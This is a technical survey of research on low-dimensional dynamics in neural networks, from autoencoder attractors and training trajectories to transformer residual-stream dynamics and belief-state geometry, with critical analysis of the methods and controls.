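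Fumero and colleagues propose that attractors can show where a model lies between memorising its training data and generalising from it. They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with 2 to 512 latent variables on three image collections. Starting from training images, they applied the map repeatedly until it converged, then decoded the attractors. They measured memorisation by the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the closest training image, which is 1 if the two differ only in overall brightness.

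Models with 2 to 16 latent variables tended to have attractors that closely resembled training images, and they reconstructed new images poorly. With more latent variables, the attractors resembled training images less and the models reconstructed new images more accurately. A model with 128 latent variables went through a similar change during training. At first all codes led to a single attractor, but later there were many attractors and the model reconstructed new images well.

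Cosine similarity is a loose measure of memorisation, though. A blurred average of many handwritten sevens can have a high cosine similarity to one particular seven without containing any detail specific to that seven. A narrow autoencoder might produce such averages because it has too little room for the details.

The method also works on larger pretrained models. For the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion, Fumero and colleagues computed 4,096 attractors from random noise and used small numbers of them to rebuild pictures from six datasets. The reconstruction errors were lower than with random perpendicular vectors, which suggests that the attractors contain some information about images, although this is a weak baseline.

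One experiment measured how far an image's trajectory stayed from the attractors of 2,000 training images in a vision transformer trained to fill in masked parts of images. This distance ranked an image from an unfamiliar dataset as more unusual than a familiar image 91% to 93% of the time. The comparison method averaged the distances to 2,000 neighbours and did worse than chance on two of the four datasets, so beating it is not strong evidence for the trajectory measure.

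The map does not extend directly to a classifier, because a classifier takes images as input but outputs class probabilities. Fumero and colleagues suggest adding a decoder to a trained network or training an autoencoder on its activations, but some of the resulting attractors might be due to the added network. Even for an ordinary autoencoder, the attractors describe what would happen if its output were repeatedly fed back in, whereas in normal use it runs once.

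### A shared path through predictions

When time is measured in training steps, a network's state consists mainly of its weights, which are hard to compare across architectures. For example, a weight in a convolutional filter has no counterpart in a vision transformer. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compare the networks' predictions instead.

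For N images and C classes, a network's predictions consist of N(C − 1) independent probabilities, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If two networks give class c the probabilities pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) on image n, the distance between them is

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

The inner sum measures how much the two predictions for an image overlap, and it is 1 if they are identical. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has an overlap of √0.1 with the correct label on every image, so its distance from the truth is about 1.15.

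Averaging the logarithms keeps the distances informative. If the overlap is 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the product of the overlaps is about 10^−218, and a distance based on this product would make two nearly identical networks appear completely different. Averaging the logarithms gives a distance of 0.01.

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation, data augmentation and random initial weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, produced 792 models. Convolutional networks were well represented in both experiments, which also included vision transformers. The CIFAR-10 experiment included fully connected networks as well.

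They then looked for a few coordinates that preserve the distances between all these models. The method resembles PCA but allows some coordinates to contribute negatively to squared distances. If Λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of the centred distance matrix, in order of size, the quality of the first three coordinates is

1 − √( Σₖ₌₄… Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ² )

This measure, called the explained stress, was 76% for CIFAR-10 and nearly 84% for ImageNet, and it rose to 98% and 96% with 50 coordinates. It is not a share of variance, and a single long random walk would score about 92% with three coordinates. It is more informative that thousands of separate training runs share the same coordinates, because independent random walks would not.

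Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because networks with typical initial weights start near equal probabilities for every class and the successful ones end near the correct labels. Their paths could still differ in between, but Mao and colleagues found that they lay close together and were quite different from the shortest route between the two ends. Some networks that had first learned random labels started from very different predictions but soon joined the same path.

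Architecture visibly affected the path, while the optimiser and regularisation had little effect. Larger networks followed a similar path to smaller ones of the same kind but made more progress with each update. The three coordinates are therefore not state variables for the collection as a whole, because a large and a small network can be at the same position and the next update will move the large one further.

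The coordinates are also a poor guide to performance on new images, because networks that are close together at the end of the path can differ greatly in how well they generalise. Every architecture had a median error of at most 1.5% on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the median error on test images ranged from 9.6% for a large ResNet to 39.7% for a fully connected network.

### Why the path has few dimensions

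Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that deep networks trace a low-dimensional path because of the task, meaning the structure of the inputs and targets. A model that can produce only a narrow range of predictions would also trace such a path, but this cannot explain the result for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit random labels.

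Linear classifiers trained on the same images followed similar paths. Two coordinates explained about 71% of the stress for the whole collection of models. Coordinates calculated from the linear models alone represented the whole collection nearly as well, though they fit the deep networks somewhat less well. The dynamics of linear regression can be solved exactly.

Let r(t) be the list of prediction errors on the n training examples after t updates, X the matrix of inputs with one example per row, and α the learning rate. Gradient descent gives

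r(t+1) = (I − αK) r(t), where K = XXᵀ/n

The matrix K measures how similar the training inputs are to each other. Along its i-th eigenvector, with eigenvalue λᵢ, the error after t updates is

cᵢ(t) = (1 − αλᵢ)ᵗ cᵢ(0)

Errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore disappear quickly, while errors along the other eigenvectors hardly change. Mao and colleagues show that the eigenvalues fall steeply for pixels, text and sound. In their analysis, they assume λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c), where c is the rate of decline.

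With c = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, each update halves the error along the first eigenvector. After 100 updates, the error along the third is down to about 0.1% of its starting value, the fifth still has 40%, and the tenth has more than 99%. Only about five directions have changed much. In general, direction i starts to change noticeably when αλᵢt is about 1, which gives

i ≈ 1 + ln(αt)/c

A hundred times as many updates would therefore add fewer than five directions in this example.

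If the initial weights are large compared with the weights that generated the targets, different runs begin with widely spread predictions, and their trajectories together take up more dimensions.

In linear regression, the errors along the leading eigenvectors come close to being governing variables. Each error evolves independently by a known rule, which is a reason to prefer these errors to mixtures of them, and the first few determine most of the change in the predictions. The experiments on image networks show only that a small number of dimensions captures most of the differences between models. Linear regression remains an analogy for these networks, because in a deep network the matrix that takes the place of K can change as the weights change.

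### Models of the changing weights

Other researchers study the weights themselves. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) summarise the weights with 14 statistics, such as their means, variances and norms (measures of overall size). They then fit a hidden Markov model to these statistics, with a separate normal distribution for each hidden state. They choose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra states.

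ResNet18, a convolutional network, went through the same states in the same order in all 40 training runs on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Each run used a different random seed. Small transformers that learned modular addition took several routes instead. On the fastest route, the norm of the weights first fell by 1.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on slower ones.

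The tasks only partly explain this difference. When Hu and colleagues removed the residual connections and batch normalisation (which standardises activations during training) from ResNet18, its training runs also began to pass through detour states, which some runs skip and which are associated with slower learning. Conversely, changes that stabilised training eliminated detour states in the arithmetic tasks.

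For the standard ResNet18, the norms increased at every transition, so the hidden states may simply divide a steady drift into segments. The states are useful labels for stages of training, but one can't rebuild the network from them, because the statistics are far from a complete description of it. For example, shuffling the columns of one weight matrix leaves its mean, variance, norm and singular values unchanged but usually ruins the network's output.

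A model that predicts the next weights must also account for the order of the training examples, because the same weights change differently depending on which examples come next. *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2021) therefore fits a separate linear model to each epoch (one pass through the data) and treats the order within it as fixed. The paper studies two convolutional networks, MnistNet and ResNet-20.

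In such a model, the component with eigenvalue 1 neither grows nor decays, so it predicts where the weights would settle if the order of examples stayed the same. Redman and colleagues used this prediction to choose which weights to keep when shrinking a network. During the first ten epochs of training ResNet-20, their choice overlapped by roughly 95% or more with the largest current weights, even when they kept only one weight in 64. For this purpose, the linear model added little beyond selecting the largest current weights.

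In *Learning Linear Embeddings for Non-Linear Network Dynamics with Koopman Message Passing*, Yeh, Flood and colleagues (2023) look for a single linear rule that covers all of training. They use an autoencoder with linear latent dynamics, much like that of Lusch and colleagues, but their encoder takes the connections between the network's parameters into account. For each kind of network, they generated 10,000 training runs from random initial weights and fit the model to 8,000.

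They varied the number of latent variables for two very small networks. One was a fully connected network with 106 parameters that classified wines by their chemistry. The other was a convolutional network with 194 parameters that told apart two digits in 8 × 8 images. Their score is

r = (l₀ − l_pred)/(l₀ − l_true)

where l₀ is the loss at the start of training, l_true the loss at the end, and l_pred the loss with the predicted final weights. With eight latent variables, the score was 98.2% for the fully connected network and 100.7% for the convolutional one. With four it was 90.1% and 0.1%.

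However, this score depends only on the final loss. A decoder that ignored the initial weights and always returned the same well-trained network would score about 100%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not predict the exact path of the weights. Eight numbers of ordinary precision could hardly preserve 194 independently chosen initial weights, so the latent variables must omit much of what distinguishes one run from another. The latent variables do capture the approach to a good solution, though the networks are thousands of times smaller than those Mao and colleagues trained.

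Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, asks which combined movements of the weights change a network's output. The method records the updates v(t) = θ(t+1) − θ(t), where θ is the list of all weights, and uses a singular value decomposition to write each as a sum over fixed directions uₖ:

v(t) = Σₖ aₖ(t) uₖ

If J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, direction k changes the output at step t by approximately

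aₖ(t) J(θ(t)) uₖ

Adding these contributions over time reconstructs everything the network has learned. For small networks trained to reproduce a sine curve, ten directions explained 99.8% of the variance in the accumulated change after 20,000 epochs, averaged over 15 runs. A medium-sized network in this experiment had 193 directions available.

When Honarvar kept J at its initial value, the reconstruction got worse as training went on. J is constant in linear regression, so this result shows one limit of the analogy between linear and deep networks. The number of important directions also depended on the task, as one would expect from Mao and colleagues' explanation. In small transformers, it was about 4 for copying a symbol and 13 for memorising random labels, although all the models learned their training examples perfectly.

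Honarvar also intervened in training. In a task that required finding what had followed an earlier symbol, suppressing movement along the leading directions reduced accuracy on new examples, while suppressing a comparable amount of movement in other directions did not. This is better evidence that the directions matter than a good reconstruction alone. The framework has also been extended to an autoencoder for CIFAR-100 images, but the training intervention used transformers.

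The leading directions depend on how the weights are scaled. In a network whose units output max(0, a), one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output, but this changes the sizes of the updates and therefore the leading directions. Finding these directions also requires a recording of a complete training run. They describe how the weights moved but do not provide a rule for calculating the next update, so they are not governing variables.

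## Transformers: change from layer to layer

A transformer's residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so researchers can compare states from different layers directly. They have used this to plot the path of a language model's state through the layers, fit a linear rule to that path, and detect wrong answers from it.

### Sixty-four states of one token

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B while it read passages from Wikipedia. They analysed only the last token of each passage and took its vector twice in each of the 32 layers, before the attention step and before the feed-forward step. Each passage gives a path of 64 states, with 4,096 numbers per state. Most of their results come from 1,000 passages.

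Across passages, an entry's value in one state had a correlation above 0.8 with its value in the next, even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Some continuity is expected because each state is the previous state plus an update. If the update is independent of the state and has half its standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The researchers nevertheless found the continuity surprising, since nothing in the architecture gives single entries a special role. The distance between successive states also grew with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model.

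To see the whole path, they trained an autoencoder to compress each state into two numbers. The average path in this plane curved at first, then straightened as its steps grew longer. On unseen passages, the autoencoder reconstructed late layers better than early ones, with a sharp improvement after the first few layers. PCA likewise needed more components for the early layers.

The autoencoder treats the 64 states of a passage as separate examples, so the curve is not a rule for how the state changes. Neighbouring states are similar and the encoder is continuous, so their codes will usually lie close together and form a path.

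The two numbers might also encode little more than depth. Suppose the code contains only the layer number and the decoder returns the average state of that layer. The decoder would then reconstruct what all passages share at each layer, and every passage would follow the same clean path, but the code would contain nothing about the text. One could check for this by measuring how much of the variance between passages is explained by the code within each layer.

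The better reconstruction of late layers may also have a simple cause, which is that the vectors grow longer with depth and the loss is a squared error. If late vectors are ten times as long as early ones, the same percentage error adds 100 times as much to the loss, so fitting the early layers does little to reduce it. PCA on all the layers together has the same bias.

### Rotations

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each of the 4,096 entries against its gradient, meaning its rate of change from one state to the next. The points moved in loops, often spiralling outwards. They counted the loops by adding up the changes in the path's direction. The average was 10.74 rotations over the 64 states, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They say the pattern resembles unstable periodic orbits.

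However, any quantity that goes up and down will loop in such a plot. The point moves right in the upper half, where the gradient is positive and the quantity is rising, and left in the lower half, so every fluctuation produces a clockwise turn.

A random walk shows how many rotations to expect from this alone. Let a(l) be the entry's value in state l, and let each step e(l) = a(l) − a(l−1) be an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Standard software estimates the gradient as half the difference between the values on either side, [a(l+1) − a(l−1)]/2. The arrow from one point in the plot to the next is then

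( e(l+1), [e(l+2) − e(l)]/2 )

Stretching the vertical axis by √2 gives the arrows the same variance in both directions and hardly affects the number of rotations. Each arrow then has a correlation of 1/√2 with the previous arrow turned clockwise by 90°. For normally distributed steps, the average turn is this correlation times a quarter of a rotation, or 0.177 rotations. A path of 64 points has 62 turns, so it makes about 11 rotations on average. The 10.74 rotations in Llama are therefore about the number expected from pure noise.

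The shuffled control does not detect this. If each value keeps its gradient when the layers are shuffled, every order is as likely as its reverse. Reversing a path reverses its rotation, so the average rotation is then zero for any data. Recalculating the gradient after each shuffle would have restored the clockwise turning, so the near-zero result suggests that the researchers shuffled each value together with its gradient. Random walks with matching step sizes would have been a better control.

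### Displacing the state

An attractor should pull a displaced state back. To test for this, Fernando and Guitchounts "teleported" the residual stream to other positions. They laid a grid, typically 10 × 10 points, over the plane of the first two principal components and converted each point back into 4,096 numbers. They replaced the model's own state at the input to a chosen layer with these numbers, let the model continue, and drew an arrow to show the movement over the next 12 states. The prompt was a line from the film *2001*, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

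After displacements at layer 0, the paths varied widely and often ended far from the undisturbed path. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, they stayed closer to each other and to the undisturbed path. The effect was most drastic at layer 31. This is the last layer (numbering starts at 0), so there was hardly any computation left to bring the state back.

According to the paper's abstract, the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the lower layers, and according to its discussion, self-correction is most robust there. The recovery at layer 7 fits this account, but the recovery at layers 15 and 23 and the failure at layer 0 do not. The results better support a claim about the middle of the network than one about its lower layers.

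Teleporting also changes much more than two coordinates, because the conversion back to 4,096 numbers sets the other 4,094 directions to their average over all layers and passages. This erases most of what distinguishes one text from another, so even a grid point on the undisturbed path gives the model an unusual state. Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that the method shows how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts. They also suspect that processing ordinary Wikipedia text is a simple task and that harder tasks would reveal richer dynamics.

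If the experiment replaced only the last token's vector, attention could have restored some of the lost information from the other tokens. A return to the original path would then be partly due to states that the plot doesn't show.

### Whether displacements shrink

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to the residual stream at one layer and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the displacement along the added direction decayed exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens disturbances.

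The cosine similarity can rise even if nothing weakens the disturbance. Suppose the undisturbed state is (20, 0) and the disturbed one is (20, 10). Their cosine similarity is 0.89. If later layers add (80, 0) to both, the states become (100, 0) and (100, 10). The similarity rises to 0.995, but the states are still 10 apart. The decay along the direction of the original disturbance is better evidence that later layers weaken it, although the same decay would appear if the displacement rotated into other directions without shrinking.

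The residual connection makes it harder for a disturbance to shrink. Let δ be a small displacement and J the matrix of derivatives of the update that a block adds. After the block, the squared length of the displacement is

‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2δᵀJδ

If the displacement does not change the block's update, Jδ = 0 and the displacement passes through unchanged. To shrink the displacement, the change in the update must oppose it, with 2δᵀJδ < −‖Jδ‖². Blocks cannot do this for every displacement, because the residual stream is normalised before they receive it. In models such as Llama, which divide each vector by its overall size, making the state 10% longer leaves the block's update the same, so the extra length passes on in full. *Chaos in reason* (2026) identifies this route past the normalisation as the reason a disturbance can persist and eventually grow.

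Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the exact Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input) for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17–30% of the eigenvalues had a size above 1, so most modes were contracting. This fits the earlier recovery at layers 7 and 15, but layer 23 is outside this range. Also, eigenvalues alone determine how much a single layer can stretch or shrink a change in its input only if the eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, which they were not.

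They then multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to find out how a small displacement at one layer affects the final state. To count the directions that matter, they used the effective rank

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼ σⱼ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the product. If three directions have equal effects and the others have none, the effective rank is 3. For the last layer of Llama alone it was about 436, and for all 32 layers together it was 6.7. A small change to the initial vector therefore mostly affects the final one through about seven directions.

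Training produced much of this bottleneck. In OLMo, the effective rank for the whole stack was about 326 with random initial weights and 42 at the end of pretraining. This is a fall by a factor of about eight, not the two orders of magnitude the paper reports. An untrained network is a stronger control than shuffled layers because it has the same architecture, including the residual connections.

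The researchers also removed the part of the Jacobians that makes their eigenvectors non-perpendicular, while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so the eigenvalues alone do not explain the bottleneck. A method that uses only eigenvalues would miss much of it.

As with the low-rank memories of linear-attention models, the sensitive directions can differ from text to text, so finding seven of them does not mean there are seven state variables.

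The same paper also reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which the researchers interpret as rotation. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent normal random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex. Adding the identity matrix, as a residual connection does, shifts every eigenvalue by 1, so the complex ones stay complex. The high share of complex eigenvalues is therefore not evidence that the model has learned rotations.

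### One linear map for all layers

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, by Subhradeep Kayal and Ali Dashti, comes closer to a rule for how the state changes. They used dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to fit a linear map from each layer's state to the next. The texts were questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 academic and professional subjects. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers per state. They took 100 questions from each subject, which gave 3,600 steps from one state to the next per subject.

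1. Put the state before each step in a column of a matrix X, and the state after it in the same column of a matrix Y. The aim is to find a matrix A that makes ‖Y − AX‖² as small as possible.
2. Find the 100 most important directions of X with a singular value decomposition, X ≈ UΣVᵀ. An unrestricted A would have about 4.2 million coefficients, too many for this amount of data.
3. Calculate the map within these directions, Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, which is a 100 × 100 matrix.
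4. Find the eigenvectors w and eigenvalues λ of Ã. Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in the model's own space, φ = YVΣ⁻¹w, called a mode. One application of the map multiplies a mode by λ.
5. Rank the modes by how much they contribute to the recorded states.

Kayal and Dashti also rescale the data first, but this does not affect the linear map. *ReLaX* (2025), which applies DMD to reasoning models, warns that the method often produces spurious eigenvalues in complex systems. A mode therefore needs evidence beyond the fit itself.

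The map is the same for every layer, so it averages over layers that do different things. Suppose the state is a single number, which one layer doubles and the next halves, so that it goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1. The best single multiplier is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8

It predicts 0.8 and 1.6, where the correct values are 2 and 1, and so describes neither layer.

For Qwen, the average distance between the predicted and the true next state was 0.184 times the length of the true state, but the error varied greatly between steps. At the first step, which starts from the raw token vector, the map explained none of the variance (−4%). It explained about 99% at each step from layer 3 to layer 33, and 73% at the last step. Six other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, were also almost linear in the middle layers and less linear at both ends.

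### Copying the previous layer

When states barely change from one layer to the next, even the simplest baseline, which predicts no change, has a low error. On five randomly chosen subjects, this baseline had an average error of 0.245 and the linear map had an error of 0.190, which is 22% lower. In squared terms, the map accounted for roughly 40% of the change between layers.

The 99% figure sounds more impressive because Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as one minus the squared error, so an error of 0.245 already counts as 94%. They report the copying baseline only as an average over all layers, so it is unclear how much the map improves on copying in the interior layers, where copying may also work very well.

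They also tried a nonlinear version, kernel DMD, but its best error was 0.64, far worse than copying. They take this as support for the linear map, but the failure of this one method is little evidence about whether a better nonlinear method would improve on the linear map.

As in the KANN tests on recurrent networks, every prediction starts from a true state. In a rollout, where each prediction starts from the previous one, an eigenvalue that is 3% too large would make its mode 2.4 times too large after 30 steps. Without a rollout, we cannot tell whether the map describes the path through the layers or only the similarity between neighbouring layers.

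### Whether topics differ in their dynamics

Kayal and Dashti took the 50 leading modes of each subject as its "fingerprint" and compared the subspaces that the fingerprints span. For 72% of the subjects, the nearest other subject belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split a subject's questions in half and made a fingerprint from each, the nearest match to one half was the other half 97% of the time. Some neighbours were less obvious, such as econometrics and computer security, which were both close to machine learning. The researchers suggest that the model may process these subjects in similar ways.

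We can attribute this to dynamics only if the states alone do not separate the subjects equally well. A natural control is the principal subspace, the directions in which a subject's states vary most, which does not depend on the order of the states. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with this subspace or with a subject's average state, and that either might produce the same groups.

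The principal subspace would plausibly do well. With all 100 modes instead of 50, the share of same-category neighbours was again 72%. Together, the 100 modes span the same subspace as the columns of YV, whatever the eigenvectors and eigenvalues are, so this result did not depend on the eigenvectors, which contain the information about dynamics. If each state were identical to the previous one, Y would equal X, and this subspace would be exactly the principal subspace of the states. Consecutive states are similar, so the two subspaces are probably close.

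The number of modes also matters when looking for a short description. With one mode, 44% of neighbours were in the same category, and with ten, 65% were. Information about topics is spread over many directions, with no sign that two or three variables govern it.

### Detecting wrong answers from the path

A practical use of layer trajectories is to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen language model on a question together with a candidate answer. For each token, they subtracted each layer's state from the next layer's to get a displacement. They fed these displacements to a small LSTM in sequence, going through all the layers for one token before starting the next, and the LSTM learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

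Displacements are meant to subtract out content that stays the same from layer to layer, such as the identity of a word. A classifier that uses them should then depend less on the vocabulary of its training questions. For comparison, Damirchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the state at one middle layer.

When trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, the trajectory classifier averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for the probe. The classifier had the higher average for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. Simple measures such as the speed and curvature of the path were inconsistent across benchmarks.

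One result suggests that something other than reasoning helps the classifier. It scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Ordinary transfer should not beat training on the same kind of question by this much, so a difference in format between the correct and incorrect answers may be responsible.

Damirchi and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. After training on ARC-Challenge, a version that ignored the order of the displacements averaged 73.2% on the other benchmarks, so the order carried some information. The benefit of displacements was less clear. The same LSTM scored higher with the original states (83.6%) than with displacements after training on ARC-Challenge, but lower after training on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%).

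A displacement doesn't show where the state was, although the next change normally depends on that position. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* presents a detector that restores some of this information. It combines the displacement LSTM with two other parts. One assigns the answer's last token to one of 128 learned regions based on its state at six layers, and the other records the direction of the state vector at those layers, but not its length. The researchers scored a question as correct only if the right answer ranked above every wrong one.

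The table gives the average percentage correct on eight reasoning benchmarks, after training on each of three benchmarks in turn.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.7 | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| Displacements only | 66.4 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| Displacements, region and direction | 74.7 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

In this replication, the displacement method was only slightly better than the probe on Llama, equal to it on one Qwen model and worse on the other. When trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the method was 62.2% accurate, compared with the 82.2% that Damirchi and colleagues reported. The strict scoring may explain part of this gap. The replication also chose the probe's layer using validation data instead of always using the middle layer, which made the comparison fairer to the probe.

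The combined detector was clearly better than both, and several controls support this result. A displacement LSTM with five times as many parameters as the combined detector still did worse. A regression could recover almost nothing of an answer's wording from the detector's features, and somewhat more from a raw state. The researchers also excluded two popular benchmarks because choosing the shortest answer scored 88.8% on one and 95.9% on the other.

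The detector did worse than the language model's own probabilities on factual errors. On three sets in which each wrong answer changes a single fact, choosing the most probable answer under the model scored 57.9%, 72.3% and 74.6%, while the detector scored 51.9%, 58.2% and 69.5%. On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector scored 18 points higher than the model's probabilities. All of these tests had the detector choose among given answers, so its ability to judge a single answer is untested.

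The average reasoning score was highest, at 75.6%, when the region and direction came from the middle third of Llama's layers. It was 63.7% for the first third and 69.5% for the last. For these benchmarks, information about correctness is therefore easiest to read well before the output.

### How far the evidence goes

The layer studies have covered only the early tests on the list for a low-dimensional representation. Fernando and Guitchounts tested reconstruction on unseen passages, but did not compare it with a random walk or with a baseline that returns each layer's average state. Kayal and Dashti included a useful baseline and showed that their fingerprints are stable when the questions change. The two answer detectors predict a known quantity, whether an answer is correct, on benchmarks they did not see in training. This shows that the path contains information about correctness, but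 a detector can work well without a complete state or a rule for how the state changes.

None of the four includes a rollout from an early layer to later ones. Such a test would be demanding because the latent rule would need to account for the layer number and what attention brings in from other tokens. The long-run test hardly applies because the path through the layers is so short.

Teleporting is the only intervention among these experiments, and its results could not be checked against a prediction because the autoencoder had no rule for where a displaced latent state should go next. Kayal and Dashti have such a rule, but they did not intervene on their modes. One could test the rule by shifting a state along a mode with eigenvalue λ, in an interior layer where the map fits well, and measuring whether the displacement is λ times as large one layer later. Displacements of the same size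 in random directions would show whether the modes behave differently from other directions.

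## Transformers: change from token to token

A transformer applies the same weights at every token of a text, whereas its weights differ from layer to layer, and a text can be thousands of tokens long. To predict well, the model has to track whatever in the earlier text bears on the tokens to come. Nobody can write down this information for natural language, but researchers can calculate it exactly for artificial text generated by a known random process, then look for it inside a trained transformer.

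### Belief states

Such text can come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens usually can't tell which state the process is in, but can calculate how likely each state is given all the tokens so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. The next token is one that A emits with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A becomes

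(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.818

The process then stays where it is with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2, so the belief in A before the next token is

0.818 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.691

One formula covers both steps for any hidden Markov model. Let η be the row of beliefs, and let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. Then

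η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new token, so beliefs have closed dynamics with the tokens as input. A belief over n hidden states can be described by n − 1 numbers, because its n probabilities must add up to one.

A belief can contain more than the probabilities of the next token. Consider a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer sees 10 instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token is 0 with probability one half. But the token after that is always 0 if the observer saw 01, and is 1 with probability three quarters if the observer saw 10.

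### A fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token represents these beliefs. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, one matching each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

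The beliefs are points in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves every point, turning the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Three possible tokens produce three copies, the next token produces three copies of each of these, and so on. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, which is a much more specific prediction than a line or a ring.

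The transformer had four layers, 64 numbers per token and room for ten tokens of context. For every possible input, Shai and colleagues recorded the final layer's vector a and calculated the true belief b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that minimise

Σ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

The resulting two-dimensional projection of the activations closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs as a control, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. A linear map therefore cannot produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

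For Mess3, however, the probabilities of the next token determine the belief. Any network that predicts this process well must therefore have information about the belief in its final layer, and the new finding is only that this information appears in linear form. A second process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token, so those probabilities don't determine the belief.

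The vectors of all the layers joined together represented these beliefs well, though no single layer did. Distances between beliefs in this representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting tokens after the next one. This result is less secure than the one for Mess3, because the regression uses at least 256 numbers per input, while there are at most 2,046 different inputs of up to ten bits. The cross-validation in the paper is for Mess3.

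In both experiments, the researchers fitted the map to beliefs they already knew, so this method can confirm a predicted state but cannot discover an unknown one. It meets half of the known-variable validation test, since the latent vectors predict the known variables. Shai and colleagues also point out that they tested whether the network represents beliefs, not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

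### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the one before, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single-layer transformer handles this mismatch on Mess3 data.

An attention head adds up one contribution from each earlier token, multiplied by a weight. If each contribution can depend only on its own token and on how long ago that token appeared, a natural approximation to the belief at position d is

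π + Σₛ [ P(state at d | token at s) − π ], with s running from 1 to d

Here π is the observer's belief before seeing any tokens. Each token adds the correction the observer would make after seeing only that token. For Mess3, a correction shrinks at each step to 1 − 3x times its previous size, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state.

The sum is not a proper belief. With the probabilities of the 2024 experiment, seeing the same token twice raises the true belief in the matching state from 1/3 to 0.975. The approximation gives

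0.333 + 0.517 + 0.439 = 1.289

which is greater than one, because it counts each token's evidence in full even when the tokens agree. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same two stages in the network. After attention, the activations formed an intricate fractal that differed from the true one, and after the feed-forward network they matched the true beliefs. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens appeared and fell with distance as the theory predicts.

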